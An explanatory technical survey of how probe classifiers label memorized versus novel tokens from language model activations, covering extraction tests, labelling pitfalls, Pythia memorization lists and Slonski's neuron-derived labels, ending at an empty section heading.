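# Probe classifiers that label memorized and novel tokens from language model activations

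## Memorized text, activations and probes

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents and can later reproduce parts of them word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. A memorization probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes as it processes text, called activations, and estimates whether the model is reciting memorized text.

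Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable weights, can recite the Gettysburg Address. It cannot recite a less famous speech that urges listeners to put family and friends ahead of exams and business deals, although it can produce fluent English in a similar style. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) compares the two speeches. The second is a matched control, a non-memorized text that resembles the memorized one in genre, style and length, so genre alone does not distinguish them. Slonski coloured each text by the value of a single unit inside the model, and the colours showed that the unit took different values on the two speeches.

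Reliable labels for memorized tokens would help with several problems. Training data contains phone numbers and e-mail addresses, which a model may repeat to a stranger. Publishers want to know whether a model has memorized their text. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of its articles from their opening sentences, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post. Researchers who score models on public benchmarks worry that the questions were in the training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) applies probes to that problem. Probes could also help check a company's claim that its model has forgotten a text, since a model that no longer recites the text may still encode it. Rupa and Andy (2026) propose in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that an outside auditor fit a probe to find out.

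### From text to activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("giraffe" may become "gira" and "ffe"). At every position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same continuation. If the program samples at random instead, the probability of generating a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long passage is therefore likely to be reproduced exactly only if every token has a probability close to 1. A fifty-token passage is reproduced about 60% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.99, but only about 0.5% of the time if each has a probability of 0.9.

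The loss on a token measures how badly the model predicted it. It equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The older detectors relied on recited text having low loss, but stock phrases and regular patterns have low loss too, which is why Slonski examines the model's activations.

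Pythia is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers (2,048 in Pythia 1B) and passes the list through a stack of layers (16 in Pythia 1B). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. The update comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, which works on one position at a time. The MLP has a hidden layer of units called MLP neurons (8,192 in Pythia 1B). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The MLP then combines the neurons' outputs and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

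An activation is a number that the model computes inside a layer at one token position. It can reflect the current token and earlier tokens, but not later ones. An experimenter who wants to detect recitation has to choose a layer, and then either the residual stream or the MLP neurons within it.

### What counts as memorized

A detector needs examples with known answers, which commonly come from observing the model's output. In an extraction test, the experimenter prompts the model with the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the true text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define this formally in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if there is a prompt p of length k such that p followed by s occurs in the training data and the model produces s from p by greedy decoding. For example, if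 the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) set k to 32 and compared the next 32 generated tokens with the original. If all 32 match, the passage is called 32-extractable, or k-extractable in general. They also recorded the share of tokens that matched at each position, and counted a passage as memorized only if this score was 1, so a single wrong token ruled it out.

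The result of the test depends on k, the number of tokens of context in the prompt. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards duplicated text, a six-billion-parameter model gave exact completions for 33% of the sequences when it had 50 tokens of context and for 65% when it had 450. A passage that fails the test at one prompt length might therefore pass with a longer prompt.

Memorization is also distinct from membership. A text is a member if it was in the training data, whether or not the model can recite it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*. The control was a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. Stretches covering 68.5% of the older novel were more probable than any of the author's own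 prose in the newer one, which is evidence that the model had stored something of them. Only 12.3% of the novel was text that the model would reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts.

Predictability is the other thing to keep separate. A model can continue "one, two, three, four" without having met that line in any document. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call this reconstruction: the model has learned a template and fills it in, so it can reproduce a sequence perfectly that never appeared in training. (They reserve "recitation" for text with at least six duplicates in the training data. In the broader sense, a model recites whenever it generates memorized text word for word, however often that text occurred.)

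Some text that a model seems to have memorized is only predictable, and how much depends heavily on the length of the match. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to two models of similar size, GPT-Neo, which was trained on the source of the prompts, and GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. Over fifty tokens, GPT-Neo completed 40% of the prompts exactly and GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. Cooper and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B. When they required a match of only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data, against a false-positive floor of 1.84% that they set from articles written after its training. At fifty tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A short match is therefore weak evidence of memorization. A long match is much better evidence,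 but extraction tests still label some predictable text as memorized.

Tokens within a recited passage also differ in what they depend on. Most models of around seven billion parameters can recite the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which ends "thank you very much". In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) replaced the residual stream at a position in the prompt with the stream from unrelated text. If the model's next token changed, that token depended on what they had overwritten. The word "thank" depended on the mention of the Dursleys, but "much" did not, since any competent model can predict it from "thank you very". If a novel token is one that the model predicts or produces without reciting a memorized passage, "much" could be labeled either memorized or novel, so studies that label single tokens need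 their own rule for such cases.

### The probe

Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run a trained model on text, collect its activations, and train a separate classifier to predict a property of the text from them. Linguists and computer scientists began using this method around 2015, largely to test whether word and sentence representations carried grammatical information. In memorization research, the classifier predicts whether a token is memorized or novel.

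The simplest version is the linear probe. Write h for the list of activations at one position. The probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a list w, and a single offset b, and it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid maps this sum to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the model is reciting at this position.

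Suppose a model has only three activations per position, and training the probe produced the weights w = (1, −0.5, 2) and the offset b = −1. At some token in the Gettysburg Address, the activations are (2, −1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, the offset brings it to 2.5, and the sigmoid of 2.5 is 0.92. At a token in the other speech, the activations are (0.5, 1, −0.5). The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1, the offset brings it to −2, and the sigmoid of −2 is 0.12. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe labels the first token memorized and the second novel. A real probe on the residual stream of Pythia 1B does the same arithmetic with 2,048 terms.

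A linear probe gives each activation a single weight. If some activation were near +3 or −3 during recitation and near 0 otherwise, no weight on it would separate the two cases. A two-layer probe could separate them, because it computes several weighted sums of h, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit), and then applies a linear probe to the results. If one sum equals the activation and another equals its negative, the two ReLU outputs add up to the activation's absolute value, which is near 3 during recitation and near 0 otherwise. However, non-linear probes can also memorize their training examples. Belinkov reviews experiments in which they did well even on randomly assigned labels for this reason.

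Training adjusts w and b so that p rises on the examples labelled "memorized" and falls on the others. The language model itself does not change. Even a linear probe can fit meaningless labels, since 2,048 weights and an offset can in general fit any labelling of 2,049 examples. Experimenters therefore report results on held-out examples that were not used in training. But if tokens from the Gettysburg Address fall on both sides of the split, the probe may score well by recognising that text. Rupa and Andy found that a probe for one memorized string against one control reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model they tried, but they learned from it only which tokens belonged to which string.

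Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens that the probe labels correctly at a given cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized token scores above a randomly chosen novel one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A probe can have a perfect AUC but low accuracy if the cut-off is in the wrong place. Suppose two memorized tokens score 0.45 and 0.40, and two novel tokens score 0.30 and 0.10. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels all four novel, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUC is 1.0 because both memorized tokens score above both novel ones. If the second memorized token scored 0.20 instead, it would fall below one of the novel tokens. Only three of the four memorized-novel pairs would then be in the right order, and the AUC would drop to 0.75.

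*Excess Separability* states the field's consensus that probe accuracy is informative only when compared with a declared control, such as the same probe's score with shuffled labels or on paraphrases. The paper also cautions that when a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

### Readable is not the same as used

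High held-out accuracy shows that information about recitation can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to recite. Belinkov considers this one of the method's main limitations and attributes it to training the model and the probe separately on different tasks.

Probes can recover information that a model does not need or has not learned. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks that learned a synthetic task in which one property of the input was noise, irrelevant to the task. Probes still recovered that property well above chance. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for an untrained version of Pythia with random weights. Probes could read certain remainders of a number from its activations because the last digits of the input determine those remainders. A memorization probe faces the same risk.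 "Four score and seven" is odd English, and the activations reflect the odd wording of the text, so a probe may detect that instead of memorization.

This is acceptable for someone who only wants labels, provided the signal holds up on new text. But stopping a model from reciting requires knowing what the model uses, which researchers can test by changing the activations and watching the output. Two such tests gave opposite results. Rupa and Andy worked on Pythia-70M, a much smaller sibling of Pythia 1B. They removed the direction that their probe reads from the residual stream at one depth, replacing h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one. The probe's lead over its paraphrase control fell at that depth from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting. The log-probability of the memorized text dropped by at most 0.116 per token, which cuts the typical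 token's probability by about a tenth. Slonski, working on Pythia 1B, subtracted a component along the probe's direction, and the loss on memorized text rose to the level of non-memorized text, while the loss on other text barely moved.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Slonski used a search algorithm to find intervention strengths, for different layers and types of activation, that would disable recitation. Its success shows that some combination of edits along these directions can do so, but is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the directions to recite. Rupa and Andy edited a single depth, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal they had removed. Their experiment shows that the model can still recite when the probe's direction is removed at one depth, but not whether it could if the direction were removed at every depth at once.

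## Labels from extraction tests: the Pythia sequences

Training a probe requires passages that the model being studied can reproduce from memory and passages that it cannot. To find them, an experimenter needs the model's weights, a copy of its training data and enough computing time to run extraction tests on a large scale. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues could get both weights and data for only four families of models: GPT-Neo, Cerebras-GPT, BLOOM and Pythia. They chose Pythia largely because all its models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, were trained on text in the same published order. The text comes from the Pile, an open collection that includes Wikipedia articles, source code and e-mails from Enron.

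Running a model once over all its training data takes about a third as much computation as training it, so Biderman and colleagues ran their 32-token test only on the first 64 of the 2,049 tokens in each training sequence. They released lists of the sequences that each model completed exactly, so other researchers can take labels from them instead of repeating the tests.

A passage missing from a list is not necessarily novel, because the lists cover only about 3% of the training text and Pythia may well be able to reproduce a passage from the middle of a sequence. Each list also applies to only one model. The 12B model had memorized 93.1% of the sequences that the 1B model had memorized, but the 1B model had memorized only 51.2% of the 12B model's. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160M model because its list looked unlike the others and they could not tell whether a bug was the cause.

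### Labelling tokens by position

The lists label whole passages. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) is an early attempt to label single tokens and predict those labels from the model's internal state. Its own extraction tests on Pythia used 32 tokens of context and continuations of 16 to 64 tokens. Generating the shortest continuations with the 12B model took about a day, even on 64 GPUs.

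Their memorization score is the one that Biderman and colleagues use. If X is the generated continuation and Y the true one,

M(X, Y) = (number of positions where X and Y have the same token) / (length of Y).

The same comparison labels each token as memorized if it matches the true token at that position and as unmemorized otherwise.

Biderman and colleagues explain the score with an invented example, in which the prompt is "The patient name is" and whole words stand in for tokens.

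| True text | Generated text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | John | unmemorized |
| Doe | Doe | memorized |
| and | and | memorized |
| she | he | unmemorized |
| lives | lives | memorized |
| in | in | memorized |
| the | the | memorized |
| United | United | memorized |
| States | Kingdom | unmemorized |
| . | . | memorized |

Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7. But the model's output gives the wrong first name, sex and country for the patient, and most of the matching tokens are ordinary English.

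Real data has the same problem. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how many minutes there are between 2:02 AM and 2:01 PM and ends with a 7, the first digit of the answer. The continuation completes the answer, 719, and starts another question of the same form, about the time between 5:46 PM and 3:32. Eleven of its sixteen tokens count as memorized, a score of 0.69. They include "how many minutes are there between", which the model could have copied from the prompt. The five unmemorized tokens are "PM" and the numbers in the new times, which the prompt does not determine. Even the matching "19" is ambiguous, because 719 is the right answer and the model might have calculated it.

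Chen and colleagues trained a separate Transformer to predict the labels. For each generated token, this classifier received the language model's last-layer activations and statistics such as the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The classifier is more powerful than a linear probe and can combine information from several positions, so its accuracy does not show whether a weighted sum of activations at a single position would be enough to predict the labels.

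The classifier's inputs also make the result hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues had already found that entropy is lower on memorized text and jumps when the model starts to generate unmemorized text. The last layer adds little information independent of entropy, because the model computes its next-token probabilities, and so their entropy, directly from that layer. The classifier may therefore have learned mainly to recognise when the model is confident. Comparing it with a classifier given only the entropy would have helped to settle this, but the paper's results table does not include this comparison.

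### Accuracy without a baseline

Across models from 70M to 12B, the classifier labelled between 77.4% and 82.1% of tokens correctly. It got every token right in only 4.7% to 10.9% of sequences. The table gives the results for the 12B model, and its last column shows the share of sequences that would be fully correct if the errors fell independently. For 16 tokens, that share is 0.803 to the 16th power, or about 3%.

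| Tokens in the continuation | Token accuracy | Sequences fully correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.3% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 80.8% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| 48 | 81.0% | 6.0% | 0.004% |
| 64 | 82.1% | 6.0% | 0.0003% |

The classifier's errors clearly cluster in certain sequences. It labels others without a single mistake, and making them four times as long hardly changes this. Chen and colleagues found that these error-free sequences mostly had low memorization scores. For the 6.9B model, none of them had a high score.

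A classifier that always answered "unmemorized" could produce this pattern, because it would be fully correct on every sequence with a score of 0 and on no other. Its token accuracy would equal the share of unmemorized tokens in the test set. Chen and colleagues do not report that share, so we can't tell how far 80% is above the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. They do report that low-scoring sequences far outnumber high-scoring ones in Pythia's training data. If the test set had the same mix, always answering "unmemorized" might be about as accurate as their classifier.

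The classifier's results vary across the printed examples. On the question about minutes, it labelled all sixteen tokens correctly as the text switched between the template and the numbers, which it could not have done by giving every token the same label. On a passage about equity funds, it identified only one of the nine memorized tokens among the sixteen. The classifier has probably learned something, but we cannot tell how much from the accuracy figures.

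The reason accuracy rises with continuation length is also unclear. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer continuations supply more training data. But once a model's output diverges from the true text, it tends not to return, so longer continuations probably also contain a larger share of unmemorized tokens. That alone would raise the accuracy of a classifier that favors the more common label.

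### Recited text that the test misses

Position-by-position labels are fragile because the model continues from its own output. In another of Biderman and colleagues' invented examples, the true text is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model generates "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Each word of "on trial for tax" comes one place late and counts as a mismatch, and the score is 0.3. After such a slip, a model might switch to a different memorized document, and every token it reproduced from that document would still count as unmemorized.

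One wrong token does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the rest of a passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. The model ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked another token and the rest of the text diverged from the original. Had it picked the true token, the model would have ranked every remaining token first. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

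One way to avoid this problem is teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the true text regardless of what it would have generated. Researchers then check at each position whether the model ranks the true next token first, so one wrong prediction affects only one label. Easy tokens remain a problem because any competent model will rank them first, even if it hasn't memorized the text.

Hayes and colleagues instead propose a label for the whole passage, which they call probabilistic extraction. With teacher forcing, one run of the model gives the probability p of the complete continuation. The chance of generating it at least once in n independent attempts is then

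1 − (1 − p)^n.

The model has a better than 90% chance of generating the 16.2% passage at least once in 14 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) turns the per-attempt probability into a yes-or-no label by setting a minimum and counting every passage that reaches it as extracted.

The choice of extraction test greatly affects how many passages are labeled memorized. On 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while random sampling with unlimited attempts could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12B model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. If an experimenter labeled every passage that greedy decoding failed to extract as novel, the probe's novel class would include many passages that the model can produce.

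With enough attempts, a model might also produce text it never memorized. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 unseen messages from a spam collection. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing a given passage within 500,000 attempts for 4.4% of the Enron passages, but for only 0.3% of the unseen messages. This is a loose control, because spam and office e-mail differ in more than whether the model trained on them.

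Exact matching also misses a recitation with one changed word. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in each 50-token stretch, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%.

Repeating the extraction test does not always reproduce the published labels. For *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues sampled sequences from Biderman and colleagues' lists and ran the models again. About 10–20% of the sequences were no longer 32-extractable, though only a small fraction of tokens had changed. Eichin and colleagues suspect that the changes came from small numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original set-up.

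That explanation is plausible because a rounding difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first, and one changed token is enough to fail a sequence. If each of the 32 tokens had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of sequences would fail. These sequences are probably still memorized in any useful sense, and Eichin and colleagues question whether strict 32-extractability is a robust definition. But if 15% of the "memorized" labels really were wrong in a test set with equal numbers of memorized and novel passages, even a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of only 92.5%.

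### Completed text that the model did not recite

The opposite error is to label text as memorized when the model would have produced it without training on it. The most direct check is to remove the text from the training data and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and collected the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so in 151,598 cases. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete as many as 40% of them.

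Most of that 40% is not evidence against extraction tests. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of all of them. These had escaped deletion because they differed slightly from the target sequences. A model that learned a speech from a copy with one different comma has still memorized the speech. When the researchers also removed any stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the sequences survived, and these were mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

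The share of extractable text that is merely predictable is below 40% and probably above 1%. The 40% figure includes text that the model memorized from near-copies, and the strict filter behind the 1% figure also deletes common phrases from which a model could have learned to predict the target. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, many of the completed sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

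The experiment is more troubling for "novel" labels, because it shows that a model can memorize a passage even when a search of the training data finds no copy. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and trained models further on garbled versions in which random tokens replaced some of the originals. With half of the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to complete one of the texts word for word, although no version contained a long stretch of it.

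Retraining takes far too much compute for routine labelling, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to remove predictable text. Prashanth and colleagues sort the sequences on the Pythia lists by simple rules. They count how often each 32-token window occurs in the Pile and reserve "recitation" for those with at least six duplicates. Among the rest, they label a sequence "reconstruction" if it repeats a short run of tokens or counts upwards in a regular pattern. The remainder is "recollection", text that the model apparently learned from a few exposures. Recollection made up 4.49% of the memorized sequences for the 70M model and 11.34% for the 12B model.

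The rules catch too little to clean the labels well. The "recollection" class still contains code that follows obvious templates other than the two the rules test for. It also contains legal and religious texts that probably occur many times, perhaps in slightly different versions. A software licence with a thousand copies counts as "recitation", however predictable its wording.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these classes correspond to anything inside the model. They trained convolutional neural networks, which are often used to classify images, to predict a sequence's class from Pythia's attention weights, which record how much each position draws on each earlier one. If a class reflects a distinct process, a classifier should be able to recognise it. They graded each scheme by the F1 score of its worst class. F1 combines the share of a class's members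 that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. Prashanth and colleagues' classes, together with non-memorized text, scored 64.7%, and "recollection" was the lowest-scoring class.

Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 schemes. The best scored 89.0% and had only three classes: non-memorized text, "guess" and "recall". A memorized sequence counts as "guess" if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt. They measured overlap with two ROUGE scores, one for shared runs of three tokens and one for the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. A score of 0.5 on either is enough. Every other memorized sequence counts as "recall".

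Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, which explains part of the improvement. After a correction for chance, the new scheme still scores 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class scheme. The overlap rule contributes little. A three-class scheme with only the template rule scored 87.7%, so most of the gain comes from no longer splitting sequences by how often they occur.

Researchers training a probe should treat "guess" sequences separately, or at least count them. Dentan and colleagues write that these make up a "significant proportion" of extractable sequences but give no percentage in the main text. The mix of sequences can change what a study finds. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in an earlier study, which had linked memorization to a single attention head, were code. A probe trained on such data might detect repetitive code and fail on speeches.

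### Filters and matched baselines

Rules about templates cannot catch every predictable continuation. For example, a model might continue the prompt "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", which involves no repetition or overlap but is a stock placeholder name. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use this example to motivate a filter based on the model's own probabilities. They estimate how probable a continuation is in general by averaging its probability after 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorized only if its continuation is probable after its own prompt and much more probable there than on average.

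With the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would count as memorized under an extraction test failed this filter. The highest figure was for four-token names of people, places and organisations, where one would expect many good guesses. More surprisingly, about 40% failed in a sample of 50-token continuations from passages that occur only once in the Pile.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. Tiwari and colleagues set it for each model to the average ratio on a set of known easy continuations. They note that this doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate. To check the ratio, they trained small models with and without each of 50 passages and measured how much the training helped the models predict the passage. The ratio agreed fairly well with this measure (correlation 0.71), but the relationship flattened for the passages that training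 helped most, probably because training on a text also raises its probability after unrelated prompts. If so, the filter could discard some of the text that a model has memorized best.

Cooper and colleagues set the cut-off with real text that the model has never seen. In their Wikipedia comparison with OLMo 2, the controls were 5,000 passages from articles written after the model's training data ended. A passage's score is the probability of its continuation, and its p-value is

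(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1).

With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control to pass. If the passage is unseen text of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so it has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. This limit holds even when the text is easy to produce, because the controls are equally easy and their scores rise too. For example, a chatbot asked to repeat a passage word for word does so equally well for seen and unseen text, so no passage passes.

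The resulting thresholds vary widely with length. For ten-token continuations, the threshold was 0.95 in one comparison, so the model had to be almost certain of the text. For fifty tokens it was about 0.000009, because unseen text almost never reaches even that probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages that passed exceeded that rate by 2.64 percentage points for fifty tokens and by 1.06 for ten. Greedy decoding had reproduced only 0.74% of the fifty-token passages, so the calibrated test detects more than three times as many memorized passages at that length.

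In Cooper and colleagues' greedy test on fifty tokens, the only match among the unseen passages turned out to be text that had been in the training data. That test checks whether a model could produce such text without having trained on it, while Tiwari and colleagues' filter checks whether the continuation depends on one particular prompt. The two studies also used different models and text, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 40% or more that failed the filter. Cooper and colleagues' test is more relevant to labelling recitation, because a model can memorize a passage that follows many different prompts.

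Good controls are not always available. A new book may quote old ones. The latest *Hunger Games* novel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", for example, and Cooper and colleagues had to remove such quotations before using the novel as a control for the first *Hunger Games* book. The Sherlock Holmes stories can have no matched control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead. Experimenters have to use other mysteries or general English prose instead, which weakens the claim.

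The test also supplies only one of the two labels a probe needs. A passage that passes is very likely memorized, but one that fails may be memorized too, since a different prompt might have elicited it. The controls are the safest novel examples, although a probe could then score well by recognising newer topics instead of recitation.

Finally, the label applies to a whole passage. If an experimenter marks all fifty tokens of a memorized passage as memorized, the probe also trains on easily predicted words, such as the "much" in "thank you very much", as examples of memorization. Labelling tokens one at a time requires an estimate of how predictable each one was, for instance from a second model with less exposure to the text.

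## From one neuron to a token-level probe in Pythia 1B

Extraction tests label whole passages and need a supply of text that the model can complete. Slonski instead started with texts that almost any language model is likely to have memorized, labelled their tokens by hand, and looked for a neuron in Pythia 1B that distinguished them from similar text. Slonski then used that neuron to label millions of tokens of ordinary text and trained the probes on them. The method needs no access to the training data, and one run of the model over a document is enough to label every token in it. Its weak point is that all the labels used to train the probes come from a single neuron.

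### Ten thousand tokens labelled by hand

The starting corpus had 100 memorized texts, including anthems, nursery rhymes, licences, song lyrics and passages from the Bible. Slonski tested each one on the model and kept it if the model gave the correct next tokens very high probabilities. Slonski doesn't state a cut-off, so someone repeating the procedure might keep a somewhat different set.

Each memorized text then needed a matched control, because memorized texts tend to come from a few genres and a comparison with random text could have turned up neurons that respond to solemn or legal language. For larger studies, Slonski suggests a language model could write the controls, for instance by revising a memorized text until nothing of the original remains.

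The hand labels apply to single tokens, so if the model had memorized only part of a text, only that part counted as memorized. When a word consists of several tokens, Slonski used only the last one, because a model can predict "ffe" after "gira" without having memorized the passage. No text could contribute more than 100 tokens, which kept the US Constitution from dominating the corpus. The resulting corpus has 10,000 tokens, half memorized and half novel, with about 50 from each memorized text. These rules do not exclude easily predicted words, so some of the tokens labelled as memorized probably do not depend on memorization.

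### Ranking neurons by Cohen's d

Slonski recorded the model's activations at every labelled token and ranked them by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' means by their typical spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled, where SD_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)].

M₁ and M₂ are the mean activations on memorized and novel tokens, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations are −5, −4 and −3 on three memorized tokens and −1, 0 and 1 on three novel ones. The means are −4 and 0, both standard deviations are 1, and d is −4. It is negative because the mean activation is lower on memorized tokens. If the values were four times as spread out around the same means, d would be −1 and the groups would overlap heavily.

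Slonski treats an absolute d of 1 or more as effective separation, which is a low bar for a labelling tool. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the means classifies only 69% of tokens correctly when d is 1. Classifying 99% correctly requires a d of about 4.7.

Many activations met the threshold, and the largest share of them came from MLP neurons. The best neuron in layer 10 (counting from 0) classified 99% of the tokens correctly on its own. The coloured speeches described earlier show the activations of neuron 6181 in this layer. The colour scale runs from −6 (memorized) to 2 (novel), with the boundary at −1.3.

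Slonski appears to have measured the 99% on the same tokens used to select the neuron. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, and warns that it distorts the resulting test. Chance can't explain much of the result here, though. Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, and even if none were related to memorization, the best would separate the groups a little by chance. In the worst case, where a neuron has the same value on every token of a text, the best would reach a d of about 0.6 with 100 texts per group, far below 4.7.

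It is harder to tell what a neuron responds to. Unit 1668 of the residual stream ranked at the top in every layer, but Slonski found that it tracks the model's certainty. Its value falls as the probability of the model's top prediction rises (the correlation is about −0.7 at layer 13), and it is low on repeated text and recalled facts as well as on recited text. The value of neuron 5422 in the layer 11 MLP depends partly on the word. Its values on "the" form a separate cluster, so a cut-off that works for most tokens could be wrong for "the".

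### Two million labels from one neuron

To avoid picking a neuron that only tracks certainty, Slonski added samples of repeated text, recalled facts and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorized. After manual and automated checks, neuron 1857, also in the MLP of layer 10, gave the most reliable labels.

The text to label came from SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens that Cerebras made by removing duplicates and low-quality documents from an earlier collection (*SlimPajama*, 2023). Pythia trained on a different collection, the Pile. Slonski took 200,000 random samples from SlimPajama, about 400 million tokens, and left out source code because its patterns differ from those of general text.

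Slonski labelled a token as memorized if it was in a run of at least ten tokens that were all on the memorized side of the neuron's cut-off, and as novel if it was in a similar run on the other side. He excluded memorized runs with an average loss above 2, since recited text should have low loss. This left one million tokens of each class, about 0.5% of the sample. The labelled tokens are probably easier to classify than tokens in general, because the rule leaves out stretches where the neuron's value keeps crossing the cut-off.

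A neuron that reliably separates famous texts from their controls may respond to something else in web pages. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes such a case in BERT, an older language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested that it encoded song titles, but the top sentences in two other datasets suggested different meanings.

More recent evidence is more favorable to interpreting single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But Slonski's labels depend on when a neuron activates, not on what it contributes. One of Shone and Dunlap's example neurons activates in unrelated contexts, adding the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool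 and for the author of a Gospel.

In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This favours training a probe, as Slonski did, over relying on the neuron itself. However, when the neuron supplies the training labels, training can average out its random errors but not its systematic ones.

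Stock phrases are likely to cause systematic errors, because Cooper and colleagues found that matches of only ten tokens are often just predictable. Their result does not apply directly, since Slonski tested a neuron's value and not the model's output. But Slonski's paper describes no extraction test on the labelled runs and no search for them in the Pile, so the average loss is the only other check on those runs.

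### What the 99.9% measures

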